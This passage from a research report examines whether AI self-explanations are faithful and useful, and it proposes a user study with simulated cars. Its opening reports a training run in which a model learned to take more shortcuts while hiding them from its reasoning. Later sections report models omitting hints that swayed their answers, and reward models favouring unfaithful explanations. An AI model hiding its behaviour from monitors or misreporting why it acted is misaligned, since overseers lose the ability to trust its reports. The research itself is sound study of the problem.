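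To estimate the effect of such training, Google analysed a small existing run that was not part of any production model, according to its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026).

| Measure | Change over the run |
|---|---|
| Features of solutions associated with shortcuts | Up 26% |
| Shortcut-related terms in the reasoning | Down 61% |
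| Share of shortcuts taken without mention | Up from 11.2% to 36.4% |

Anyone who judged the model by its reasoning would have thought it was taking slightly fewer shortcuts, when it was taking 26% more. If it took 100 shortcuts at the start and 126 at the end, the number it mentioned would have fallen from 89 to 80, while the number it took silently would have risen from about 11 to 46.

Mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant in a comparable run after the reasoning was no longer visible, which is good evidence that the pressure on the text caused the fall. The effect might be weaker in other models, since Cheng reports that Gemini models are better than OpenAI's at controlling what they write in their reasoning.

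The accident resembles preference tuning because the reward depended partly on how the model described its behaviour. The model could therefore reduce the penalty by not mentioning a shortcut it still took, just as the robot can get more reward by naming a different goal for the same route.

But the Google run differs from preference tuning in three ways. The training pressure came from a penalty for shortcuts, not from people choosing between outputs. Google applied that penalty to the reasoning by accident, whereas preference tuning scores the text on purpose. And the text was reasoning, which is part of how a model works out its answer, rather than an explanation written for a reader. The run shows that pressure on a text can make it stop reflecting the model's behaviour, but not which explanations people would reward.

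### Why high plausibility says little

*From Plausible to Actionable*, a position paper by Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026), argues that self-explanations are highly plausible but of doubtful faithfulness. Researchers usually measure plausibility by asking people to rate an explanation or by comparing it with one a person wrote for the same decision.

Herrewijnen and colleagues find two faults with using human ratings and human-written explanations to evaluate explanations. Ratings often don't account for the rater's expertise, although a lay reader may be impressed by medical terms in an explanation that a doctor would recognise as nonsense. Comparisons with a single human explanation don't account for how differently people explain the same decision. For example, two people may both call a post hateful for different reasons.

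Researchers could address these faults by recruiting experts and collecting several human explanations for each decision. This would make plausibility a better measure of whether the reasoning is sound. But a doctor who confirms that a symptom supports a diagnosis still doesn't know whether the model used that symptom.

Language models also make almost everything sound plausible. Herrewijnen and colleagues attribute this partly to training for coherent and helpful responses, and partly to sycophancy, the tendency to agree with or flatter the user. They cite two 2026 studies in which people often found a model's explanations persuasive even when its answer was wrong.

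If nearly all explanations sound plausible, a high rating is only weak evidence that an explanation is faithful. Suppose half of a model's explanations are faithful, and readers approve of 90% of the faithful ones and 85% of the unfaithful ones. A reader's approval then raises the probability that an explanation is faithful only from 50% to 51%.

Herrewijnen and colleagues want researchers to test whether self-explanations help people make better decisions, which is close to what this report means by usefulness. They add that people can't safely act on an unfaithful explanation, as with the car that seemed to obey red lights.

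### Which explanations do reward models favour?

Ferreira, Aziz and Titov (2025), in *Truthful or Fabricated?*, tested whether preference tuning makes unfaithful explanations more common. They gave a small language model, Llama 3.1 8B, two kinds of task. One was to solve a maths problem without using the solution included in the prompt. The other was to choose "his" or "her" to complete a sentence about someone such as a toolmaker, without relying on stereotypes about the job.

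For each task, the model generated 10 responses with explanations. A reward model ranked them, and the researchers used the highest- and lowest-ranked responses as a pair for DPO. They tried two reward models, both trained on preference data.

They tested whether the model had used the forbidden information by replacing that information and asking the question again. They counted an explanation as unfaithful if the model gave the correct or stereotypical answer only when it had the information, and the explanation didn't disclose its use. The table gives the share of unfaithful explanations, based on the majority of 16 responses to each question.

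| Task | Reward model | Before tuning | After ordinary tuning | After tuning with the cause disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths | Larger | 27.2% | 33.9% | 32.5% |
| Maths | Smaller | 27.2% | 34.0% | 31.6% |
| Pronouns | Larger | 14.1% | 25.0% | 11.7% |
| Pronouns | Smaller | 14.1% | 9.8% | 3.9% |

Ordinary tuning increased unfaithful explanations in three of the four cases. In the fourth, the pronoun task with the smaller reward model, it reduced them, so the result depends on what the particular reward model scores highly. When the researchers looked only at the model's most likely response to each question, unfaithful explanations increased in the same three cases, but only slightly in maths (from 24.8% to 25.7% and 27.2%).

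The problem can also appear without further training. When the larger reward model picked the best of 16 responses in the pronoun task, the share of stereotypical answers rose from 56.7% to 72.4%, while the share of explanations that acknowledged the stereotype rose only from 23.3% to 30.3%.

The instructions may have discouraged honesty, because a model that admitted using the solution also admitted breaking a rule. An earlier experiment partly addresses this concern. In *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, Chua and Evans (2025) added hints, such as a Stanford professor's opinion, to multiple-choice questions and looked at cases in which the hint changed a model's answer.

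One question asked which culture was known as the temple-mound builders. Without a hint, the model correctly chose "Mississippian", but it switched to "Hohokam" when told the professor preferred it. In one response, it explained that Mississippian seemed to fit best but that it should respect the professor's choice. In another, it simply asserted that the Hohokam had built the mounds. GPT-4o, an older language model used as the reward model, gave the honest response 0 out of 10 and the false one 9.

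Both responses gave the same wrong answer, but only the faithful one included a warning about why it might be wrong. Across three models, the unfaithful response won 63% to 71% of the comparisons that weren't ties. GPT-4o also favoured unfaithful responses when the hint was the professor's opinion, which the model had not been told to ignore.

Chua and Evans suggest that this may explain why models trained mainly on whether their final answers were correct acknowledged the hints more often. DeepSeek-R1, one such model, acknowledged the professor's influence in 59% of cases, compared with 7% for a related model without this training. They call the evidence indirect because they had no access to the developers' reward models.

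In 2023, Turpin and colleagues showed that when models such as GPT-3.5 explained their answers, they left out hints that had changed those answers. In 2024, Wen and colleagues found that models' explanations could mislead human evaluators who were short of time.

The 2025 experiments used reward models in place of people, so they don't show which explanations human raters would have chosen. The explanations also gave reasons for answers to questions, rather than the goals of an agent in a kitchen or a car. The reward would be no better at detecting a false statement of an agent's goal, but how often tuning would produce one is unknown.

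### Putting the cause into the reward

The last column of the table shows a partial solution. If the model's original answer was correct or stereotypical and removing the forbidden information changed it, Ferreira and colleagues added a sentence to the original response saying that the model had used this information. The reward model then scored this expanded response, so it could penalise a hidden violation.

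This more than halved unfaithful explanations in the pronoun task compared with ordinary tuning, but made little difference in maths. The researchers also had to know in advance which information to remove. To apply the method to the household robot, someone would have to suspect that the charger influenced its route, move the charger and see whether the robot still took the long route. If nobody thought of the charger, the reward would miss its influence, just as a policy graph misses any goal that nobody proposed.

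Other researchers reward faithfulness directly. *RewardExplainer* proposes explanations of why a reward model preferred one response to another, tests them with interventions, and trains the explainer on the results instead of on people's preferences. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) ranks pairs of explanations by a faithfulness measure, then applies DPO.

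In *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*, Cheah and Siegel (2026) inserted random words or a user's opinion into prompts and rewarded models for disclosing the insertions that affected their decisions. The effects of this training depended on the model and the setup in ways Cheah and Siegel can't yet explain.

A model trained this way may also learn to pass one test without becoming faithful in other respects. Since tests of faithfulness can give conflicting results, researchers should check the trained model with a test that was not used in its training.

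### What tuning can improve

Preference tuning is well suited to improving an explanation's wording. People are the best judges of whether a sentence is clear to them, too long or full of unfamiliar terms. One policy graph's answer was that interacting had a "0.99 probability of an expected increase of 0.01" in the chance of delivering soup. Most readers would probably prefer the equivalent "Interacting now will almost certainly make delivery slightly more likely".

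If every option in a comparison makes the same claims, people's choices can't favour a false goal over a true one. A developer could therefore use a faithful method to determine the content, and preference tuning only to train the language model that puts it into words. Herrewijnen and colleagues see this as a promising use of language models, because the models can adapt the terms and level of detail to each reader.

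They also warn that a model may distort a faithful explanation by leaving out causes, inventing them or overinterpreting the evidence. They suggest safeguards such as fixed output formats and a step that checks the result. In the soup example, this check could confirm that a rewritten sentence still names the same action and goal and describes the increase as small.

People who prefer shorter explanations may be choosing ones that omit the real cause. When Chua and Evans picked the shorter of two responses, they picked the unfaithful one 69% to 82% of the time, probably because describing a hint and its influence takes extra words. Rewarding brevity is therefore safe only if something else prevents such omissions.

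Wording that people prefer doesn't guarantee better predictions, either, as Tambwekar and Gombolay found when they compared simplified text with a decision tree.

### Can language models replace the people?

Collecting ratings and running user studies are expensive, so some researchers use language models in place of people. A simulated rater scores explanations, while a simulated participant does the whole task, such as predicting what a system will do.

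*Beyond Proxy Metrics* (2026) compares 14 models with people in five studies of explanations. It measures agreement separately for each model and task by rank correlation, which is 1 if the model and the people put the explanations in the same order, and −1 if the orders are reversed. An earlier study by De Bona and colleagues reproduced the conclusions of a single experiment with four conditions. *ConSim* (2025) cites that result in support of simulated users, but states that they do not replace studies with real people.

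A simulation can get every rating wrong and still rank the explanations correctly. Suppose people rate explanation A at 5.0 and explanation B at 4.5. If a model overrates both by 1 point, A still comes first. But if it overrates A by 0.2 and B by 0.9, B comes first, with 5.4 to A's 5.2. The order is correct only if the model adds less than 0.5 points more to B than to A. The closer people's ratings of two explanations are, the more accurate the simulation has to be, so it is least reliable for close comparisons, which most need a careful study.

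High overall agreement can also hide a systematic error. Suppose people who know an agent well compare 100 pairs of explanations and always prefer the faithful one. The faithful explanation is smoother in 80 pairs and less smooth in the other 20. A simulated rater that always picks the smoother explanation agrees with these people 80% of the time, but is wrong in all 20 pairs where the smoother explanation is unfaithful. GPT-4o's preference for unfaithful responses makes this a realistic worry.

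The people used as a benchmark may also be a narrow group. *Can LLM Assist in the Evaluation of the Quality of Machine Learning* (2025) compared language-model judges with 38 people, 32 of whom had a master's degree or a doctorate. Close agreement with this group would be weak evidence of how most passengers or owners of household robots would judge an explanation.

Direct comparisons have found important differences between real and simulated people. Gröner and Chiou (2026), in *A comparison of human and LLM-simulated participants in a writing style task*, tested programs that learn which writing style a person prefers. They compared 30 people with GPT-4o acting as a participant, and found that GPT-4o showed signs of bias and a lack of depth that kept it from accurately simulating people's behaviour. GPT-4o is an old model, so newer ones may do better.

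Simulations may also miss differences between people. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) reviews attempts to validate simulated participants. One of these attempts, a comparison with 3,200 people across 16 identities, concluded that language models can misrepresent identity groups and make their members seem too alike. A simulation with this flaw might correctly find that most people like hybrid explanations of a household robot, but miss the 36% who rate another kind higher.

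Prediction tests have a different problem, because a simulated participant may know too much. *UnexpectedParrots* (2026) describes earlier work in which simulated participants reproduced classic experiments but gave unrealistically accurate answers. A language model that has read about Overcooked may predict an agent's next move without needing the explanation, or may understand a list of conditions that would confuse a newcomer. Its score would then be a poor measure of how much the explanation helps people.

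The case for using simulations to prepare a study is stronger. *UXAgent* (2025) gave five researchers the records of 60 simulated shoppers using a real website. The researchers found the behaviour too detailed to be like that of real people, but very helpful for improving the study design. *UnexpectedParrots* uses the written reasoning of simulated participants to check whether different groups would understand a question as intended. In Winikoff's drone scenarios, the full explanations named the wrong task. A simulated trial run might have caught this mistake before any real participants read the explanations.

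## A study design for intention-based explanations

Montese and colleagues have announced a user study to measure how their driving explanations affect non-experts' trust. Montese's thesis plans, published in 2026, concern agents with several competing goals and don't mention this study, so its design may still be open.

A rise in trust would not show that the explanations are useful, because people may respond to the mere presence of an explanation. In a 1978 experiment, Langer and colleagues asked people at a library photocopier to let someone else go first. When the request was small, 60% agreed without hearing a reason, 94% agreed when told the person was in a rush, and 93% agreed when the reason was "because I have to make copies", which told them nothing new.

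Eiband, Buschek and colleagues (2019), in *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems*, looked for the same effect in a nutrition app. Thirty people used it to plan meals for a fictional mother who disliked salad, and the app recommended a salad for lunch. One group received no explanations, one real explanations, and one placebos, such as the claim that the recommendation was best "since it was calculated by the algorithm". Trust ratings were similar with placebos and real explanations, and mostly higher than with none. Nobody in the no-explanation group chose the salad, compared with four of the ten people in each of the other groups. These groups are very small, but the result shows how a study that compared Montese's explanations only with silence could mislead, since passengers might trust the car more for giving any explanation at all.

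People's reported trust may also differ from their behaviour. In *My, my, how can I resist you?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2023) had 80 people guess whether old Eurovision songs had come first or last, then showed them predictions from a simulated AI that was right half the time. Half the participants also received explanations that ChatGPT had written around a randomly chosen line of the lyrics. Fewer of them followed the AI, yet they reported more trust in it. Only 31 people completed the trust questionnaire, so the higher reported trust may be due to chance. In a study by Sun, how much people said they relied on an AI correlated at 0.425 with how often they followed its recommendations, so their answers accounted for only about 18% of the variation in their behaviour.

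### Four cars with known goals

To test usefulness, researchers need an agent that can face new situations, which rules out recorded drives. A driving simulator would work. Each car's goals should be explicitly programmed so that the researchers know them, and some of the cars should be faulty. The table describes four suitable cars.

| Car | What it does | What a passenger would need to know |
|---|---|---|
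| Sound | Drives well | Its goals |
| Wrong goal | Follows the vehicle ahead, and so stops at red lights only when that vehicle does | Its goal |
| False belief | Tries to avoid cyclists but fails to detect them at dusk | What it has detected |
| Poor control | Tries to stop in time but brakes too late on wet roads | How well it carries out its plans |

The faults differ because knowing a car's purpose should help people with some faults more than others. A passenger who knew the second car's real goal could tell when it would run a red light. The third car's goal is fine, so a passenger who hears only about the goal may become more confident in a car that can't see the cyclist. If intention-based explanations helped equally with all the faults, the researchers should suspect that the explanations had only made people more careful.

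The researchers then build a policy graph of each car from its recorded behaviour, using goals proposed by people who haven't seen the programs. Some of the resulting explanations will be wrong. The researchers should keep the wrong ones, because people would receive them in real use too, but they can use the programs to identify them and report the results for right and wrong explanations separately.

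### Six groups

Researchers assign participants at random to one of six groups. The table shows what each group might read when a car slows down for a pedestrian at a crosswalk.

| Group | Text |
|---|---|
| No explanation | None |
| Placebo | "The car slowed down because its driving system decided on a lower speed." |
| Trigger-based | "The car slowed down because a pedestrian was at the crosswalk." |
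| Intention-based, C = 0.5 | "The car slowed down to let the pedestrian at the crosswalk go first." |
| Intention-based, C = 0.9 | The same sentence, but only if the intention value is at least 0.9 |
| False intention | "The car slowed down to turn into the side street after the crosswalk." |

A trigger-based explanation names the condition that set off the action. The two intention-based groups use different thresholds for how likely the car must be to reach a goal before the policy graph attributes that goal to it. When no goal passes the threshold, participants in these groups read the placebo, so that they always have something to read. Testing a third threshold, such as 0.7, would show whether the best setting lies between the other two, but it would require another group of participants.

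Each group is there for the sake of a comparison.

| Comparison | What it isolates |
|---|---|
| Placebo and no explanation | The effect of having any text to read |
| Trigger-based and placebo | The value of information about the situation |
| Intention-based and trigger-based | What the purpose adds |
| C = 0.9 and C = 0.5 | Whether fewer but more reliable explanations work better |
| True and false intention | Whether it matters that the stated goal is the real one |

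The study needs both the placebo group and the group without an explanation. Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025), in *Beyond Satisfaction*, taught 189 people to choose the best age to start claiming US Social Security benefits. Participants practised on ten cases, then took a test of ten more without help. During practice, a third received informative explanations, a third placebos and a third no explanation. A placebo might restate that filing at 70 pays the most in the long run, while the informative version would add that the person has a long lifespan and so gains from larger monthly payments.

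| Explanation in practice | Average error in the test (years) |
|---|---|
| None | 2.87 |
| Placebo | 3.05 |
| Informative | 2.52 |

Informative explanations clearly beat placebos (p = 0.0025), but the evidence that they reduced errors compared with no explanation was weaker (p = 0.07). Comparing them only with placebos would have made them look better than they were. Satisfaction with the explaining program was the same for informative and placebo explanations, to within half a point on a seven-point scale. The same researchers' earlier chess study, *Not All Explanations are Created Equal* (2025), also found higher puzzle scores with informative explanations than with placebos, and no significant difference in satisfaction.

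A placebo text must contain no useful information, which is hard to achieve. For example, a text that mentions a lower speed may draw participants' attention to something they had missed. Before the main study, researchers can check for such clues by giving a few people only the placebo texts and the test questions, and seeing whether they do better than chance.

### A deliberately false intention

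Shymanski and colleagues regard false explanations as separate from placebos and generally unsuitable as a baseline. They are right that a false goal can do harm that an empty sentence can't, so comparing a true explanation with a false one would exaggerate the true one's benefit. The false-intention group is instead used to test whether people benefit because the stated goal is true or whether any plausible goal would help as much. Independent raters who haven't seen the car should find the true and false sentences equally plausible.

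An experiment with incorrect explanations shows how to interpret such a comparison. In *Don't be Fooled*, Spitzer, Holstein and colleagues (2024) had 160 people identify the architectural styles of buildings with different kinds of help from an AI. The incorrect explanations described features that didn't belong to the style the AI had named. Afterwards, everyone identified the styles of six more buildings without help.

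| Help during the task | Accuracy afterwards |
|---|---|
| None | 51.3% |
| AI's answer only | 65.4% |
| AI's answer and incorrect explanation | 63.3% |
| AI's answer and correct explanation | 72.5% |

People who had read correct explanations scored 9 percentage points higher than those who had read incorrect ones. Spitzer and colleagues take this as evidence that incorrect explanations impair people's skills, but people who had seen only the AI's answers scored 7 points lower than the correct-explanation group, and so only about 2 points higher than the incorrect-explanation group. The 9-point difference is also not significant at the usual 5% level (p = 0.085 after correction for several tests). The harm is clearer in people's own descriptions of the styles, where those who had read incorrect explanations scored 54.6%, compared with 62.4% for those who had seen only the AI's answers (p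 = 0.046).

False explanations also raise an ethical problem. Spitzer and colleagues cite psychological research in which misinformation kept affecting people after it was corrected. *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2025) is another reason for care. Admitting the deception in a sentence at the end of the study is therefore not enough. Researchers should replay the clips with the true goals, ask participants what each car was really doing, and correct anyone who still gives the false answer. The cars should also be fictional, so that nobody leaves with a mistaken belief about a real car.

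### What to measure, in order of weight

Prediction in new situations should count most. After watching each car with its explanations, participants predict what it will do in two situations they haven't seen, for a total of eight questions. They receive no explanations at this stage, because an explanation that contained the answer would make this a test of reading. Each faulty car must behave differently from a sound car in at least one of its two situations.

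Shymanski and colleagues cite Buçinca and colleagues' objection that neither ratings nor tests of people's mental models are good guides to how well people perform with an AI. This is a reason to measure performance as well. But Baer and colleagues make a good case for starting with prediction. They argue that if an explanation can't help people predict a system in a simple, controlled task, it is unlikely to improve their decisions in practice. Prediction also depends less on how serious particular mistakes are, which varies from one use to another.

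Researchers should report how individual scores are distributed, because an average can hide two different groups. In Baer and colleagues' study, 23 of the 51 people who received fully correct explanations got at least 80% right, while many others scored near chance. An explanation that helps half its readers a lot needs different improvements from one that helps everyone a little.

Next, to test **detection of faults**, participants watch further clips and press a button when they think a car is doing something wrong or is about to. Researchers count the faults caught and the false alarms. Fault detection needs its own measure because an explanation can improve results without helping anyone catch an error. Cabrera et al. (2023), in *Improving Human-AI Collaboration With Descriptions of AI Behavior*, told people in which kinds of cases an AI tended to fail. This only sometimes helped them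 fix those failures. More consistently, it led them to rely more on the AI in other cases, which contributed to higher overall accuracy.

The third measure is **appropriate reliance**. The car proposes a manoeuvre, and the participant accepts or overrules it. This is closer to real use than prediction is, but the result depends on how often the car is right and on the consequences of each kind of mistake.

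Time matters if two explanations lead to equally good decisions, but faster decisions are a benefit only if they are no worse. An extra sentence that takes 6 seconds to read adds 4 minutes over 40 decisions, which might be acceptable for an accident investigator but not for a passenger who has to react.

**Trust and preference** come last. Researchers should ask about trust in each car separately. An explanation that raises trust in the sound car from 3 to 4 out of 5 and lowers trust in the faulty ones from 3 to 2 has helped people tell them apart, while one that raises trust in all four cars by a point has only made people more trusting. Participants should give these ratings before they learn their scores. In the Social Security study, people saw their errors as they went along, and their satisfaction with the practice depended more on how well they had done than on which explanations they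 had received.

Ratings can fail to reveal important differences. In *Assessing Policy Updates* (2025), people saw demonstrations of how an agent had changed after their feedback. Satisfaction didn't differ significantly between demonstrations chosen to show a clear contrast and demonstrations chosen at random. But people who saw the contrasting demonstrations handed control to the agent most often and ended up with the highest-scoring agents.

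### More correct decisions, fewer errors caught

Suppose the cars make 100 proposals, of which 80 are right and 20 are wrong. Without explanations, participants accept 70% of the right proposals and 50% of the wrong ones. With explanations, they accept 90% of the right proposals and 85% of the wrong ones.

| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Right proposals accepted | 56 | 72 |
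| Right proposals rejected | 24 | 8 |
| Wrong proposals accepted | 10 | 17 |
| Wrong proposals rejected | 10 | 3 |
| **Correct decisions** | **66** | **75** |

The number of correct decisions rises by nine, so the explanations would look successful in a study that reported only this total. But participants now catch only 3 of the 20 wrong proposals instead of 10. They have also become worse at telling right proposals from wrong ones, since the gap between their acceptance rates for the two has shrunk from 20 percentage points to 5. Someone who accepted every proposal would make 80 correct decisions, more than either group made.

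Whether the explanations helped depends on how bad an accepted error is compared with a needless rejection. If a needless rejection carries a penalty of 1 and an accepted error a penalty of 5, the total penalty is 24 + 5 × 10 = 74 without explanations and 8 + 5 × 17 = 93 with them. The explanations prevent 16 needless rejections but cause 7 more accepted errors, so they are worthwhile only if an accepted error is less than 16/7, or about 2.3, times as bad as a needless rejection. That may be true when a car proposes a scenic route, but it is not true when the car proposes to drive through a crosswalk.

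Real studies have produced milder versions of this pattern. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), adding explanations to AI advice raised appropriate reliance by 2.1 or 3.8 percentage points, depending on how the advice was presented. When the advice was wrong, people overrode it 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% of the time with them, a difference that was not significant. The paper therefore warns against treating the overall gain as evidence that explanations helped people tell right advice from wrong.

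Other researchers ask people to answer before seeing the AI's answer, which allows two more specific measures. Relative AI reliance is how often people who were wrong at first switch to the AI's right answer. Relative self-reliance is how often people who were right at first keep their answer when the AI is wrong. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), explanations that included examples led to higher relative AI reliance than explanations based on features, but lower relative self-reliance than no explanation (95% confidence interval 1.0% to 24.6% lower).

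*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of these measures, notes that research on how valid they are across domains, and on which to prefer, is still limited. The car study doesn't have to settle either question. If researchers collect a first answer and publish the counts for every combination of first answer, proposal and final decision, readers can calculate whichever measure they prefer and choose how much weight to give each outcome.

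### How many people?

Suppose people who read trigger-based explanations predict correctly 35% of the time, and those who read intention-based explanations do so 50% of the time. This is about the difference between the reward forecast and the video in the Ms. Pac-Man study. Researchers usually want an 80% chance of detecting a real difference (80% power) and accept a 5% risk of a false alarm when there is none. If each person answers one question, the number needed in each group is

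n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 comes from the 5% risk and the 0.84 from the 80% chance. With p₁ = 0.50 and p₂ = 0.35, the formula gives 7.85 × 0.4775 / 0.0225, or about 167 people per group.

Asking each person more questions reduces this number, but eight answers from one person contain less information than single answers from eight people, because some people are better at the task than others. If each person answers m questions and the correlation between one person's answers is ρ, researchers multiply n by (1 + (m − 1)ρ) / m. For eight questions and a correlation of 0.2, this factor is 0.3, so 50 people per group are enough. Twenty questions would reduce this to 40, and adding more could never reduce it below 33.

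Many of the studies described so far were smaller. With 30 people per group, as in the first study of the Overcooked partner, a difference must be at least about 0.72 standard deviations for researchers to have an 80% chance of detecting it. In the car study, a difference of that size would be about 19 percentage points of accuracy. With ten people per group, as in the nutrition app study, the difference would have to be roughly 1.3 standard deviations.

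The full study needs more than 50 people per group because it makes five comparisons. If researchers divide the 5% risk equally among the comparisons, they need about 75 people per group, or 450 in total. Even 450 people are far too few to compare thresholds if the difference between them is small. A single comparison would need about 469 people per group to distinguish 50% accuracy from 45%. Researchers who mainly want to set C should therefore concentrate on that question instead of spreading participants over six groups.

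These figures also depend on a guess about how much people vary. Baer and colleagues planned for 50 people per group and assumed a standard deviation of 17 percentage points, but it was 24 among people who received fully correct explanations. Accuracy fell by 6.6 points between 100% and 85% overlap, with a confidence interval from a fall of 14.8 points to a rise of 1.7. The larger standard deviation probably contributed to this inconclusive result. A pilot study would give a better estimate of the standard deviation.

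Researchers who want to claim that two explanations are equally good have to first decide how large a difference would matter, then test whether they can rule it out. Baer and colleagues chose 10 percentage points, or two extra errors in 20 questions. They could rule out a drop of that size between 70% and 55% overlap, but not between 100% and 85%. The car study would need roughly 125 people per group to show that two explanations are equivalent to within 10 points.

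### Tuning explanations without fooling oneself

Designers can use the same measures to improve the explanations by varying the threshold, the list of goals, the wording and the amount of detail, then keeping the version that works best. But part of the best version's score is usually luck. If five versions were equally good and 50 people tried each one in the car study, the highest-scoring version would on average appear about 4 percentage points better than it is. Designers should therefore choose a version with one sample of people and test it on another, with new driving situations as well.

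They also need a rule for choosing a version, and a sensible one is to discard those that fail a faithfulness check, rank the rest by usefulness, and use preference to choose between versions that are about equally useful. The table applies this rule to four invented versions, treating differences of less than 3 percentage points as ties.

| Version | Faithfulness check | Correct predictions | People who like it best |
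|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Fails | 58% | 45% |
| 2 | Passes | 52% | 15% |
| 3 | Passes | 51% | 30% |
| 4 | Passes | 41% | 10% |

The designer should choose version 3. Version 1 does best on the other two criteria, but its results may depend on which situations were tested, as with the car that seemed to obey red lights. Versions 2 and 3 are about equally useful, and people prefer version 3. A designer who put preference first would choose version 1 instead.

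Faithfulness is a matter of degree, and a slightly inaccurate explanation may help people more than a precise one they can't follow. This is a good reason to use a pass mark instead of ranking versions by faithfulness. Baer and colleagues' results suggest that people's understanding does not improve steadily as correctness increases. In their task, lower correctness begins to hurt understanding somewhere between 100% and 70% overlap, but nobody knows where this happens for explanations that state a goal. Until someone finds out, the pass mark should at least exclude explanations that name the wrong goal.

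### Objections

The most common objection to user studies is their cost. Baer and colleagues paid each participant £3 for an estimated 20 minutes. At that rate, paying 450 people for 40 minutes each in the car study would cost £2,700, before the recruitment platform's fees. Building the simulator and the cars would cost much more, but other researchers could reuse them. The study can also be run in stages, since there is little point in comparing thresholds if intention-based explanations do no better than placebos in a first round with three groups.

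Simulated participants would be cheaper than people. Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues (2026), in *Quality Without Usefulness*, had GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 judge forecasts of a household's electricity use, with and without written explanations. The explanations did not improve accuracy in any of the five tasks, but they raised the models' stated confidence. A placebo control indicated that the increase came from the presence of text rather than its content. Explanations also seemed to make the models less likely to flag unreliable forecasts. People may react differently, but these results are good reasons to include a placebo and a fault-detection task in a human study.

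An explanation that helps people in a simulator may still fail on the road, because participants face no danger, know they are being tested, and pay more attention than a passenger on the way home from work. Failure in the simulator is stronger evidence, because an explanation that doesn't help attentive people with nothing else to do is unlikely to help distracted ones. Success in the simulator would justify a trial with real passengers, the most demanding of Doshi-Velez and Kim's three levels of evaluation, but it wouldn't show how that trial would turn out.

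Researchers have no agreed way to check faithfulness when an agent is opaque. The car study avoids this problem by using programmed goals, but the people who most need explanations deal with agents whose goals nobody knows. *Policy graphs in action* proposes a partial check, the comparison with imitation agents that Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues made in Overcooked. However, two agents can behave alike and have different goals. Researchers can also change the situation in a simulator, as in the tests proposed for the braking car. If they state which checks an explanation passed, readers can judge the claim that it is faithful. The results with programmed cars would still support using policy graphs on opaque cars only to the extent that the method works equally well on both, which researchers would have to assume.

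Finally, people may ignore or switch off explanations they dislike, even if the explanations help those who read them. Disliked explanations might also harm the system's reputation. In *The Effects of Meaningful and Meaningless Explanations on Trust*, Nourani, Kabir and colleagues (2019) found that people underestimated the accuracy of an image classifier when its explanations made less sense to them.

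This objection would justify giving more weight to preference if ratings predicted whether people keep using an explanation. A better approach is to measure use directly, by adding a button that turns the explanations off. Suppose one explanation raises accuracy by 15 percentage points among those who read it, but only 60% of people leave it on. A second raises accuracy by 8 points, and 95% leave it on. If people who switch an explanation off gain nothing, the average gains are 9.0 and 7.6 points, so the first is still better despite being less popular. If only half of people left the first one on, its average gain would fall to 7.5 points, slightly below the second's.

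### What each result would show

Before collecting any data, researchers should write down what each result would allow them to say. The table does this for the car study. The conclusions apply to the people, cars and situations tested.

| Result | What researchers could say |
|---|---|
| Trust rises as much with placebos as with intention-based explanations | People trust a car more when it offers any explanation. |
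| Intention-based explanations improve prediction compared with no explanation, but not compared with placebos | There is no evidence that the content of the explanations helps. |
| They do better than placebos but not better than trigger-based explanations | Information about the situation helps. There is no evidence that the purpose adds anything. |
| They do better than trigger-based explanations in new situations | Stating the purpose helps people predict what the car will do. |
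| True and false intentions lead to equally good predictions, and the test can rule out a difference that matters | People don't benefit from the truth of the stated goal, or the situations don't distinguish between the two goals. |
| False intentions lead to worse predictions than placebos, but to as much trust as true ones | A false goal misleads people, and their trust gives no warning of it. |
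| Prediction improves but reliance doesn't | People know more about the car but don't use this when they decide whether to overrule it. |
| Correct decisions increase but people catch fewer errors | The explanations make people more accepting. Whether this is an improvement depends on what errors cost. |
| The higher threshold leads to better predictions than the lower one | Fewer but more reliable explanations work better for this task. |
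| People predict better and catch more errors, but dislike the explanations | The explanations are useful. Designers should improve the wording and test them again. |
| No comparison is significant, and the study can't rule out a difference that matters | The study doesn't settle whether the explanations help. |
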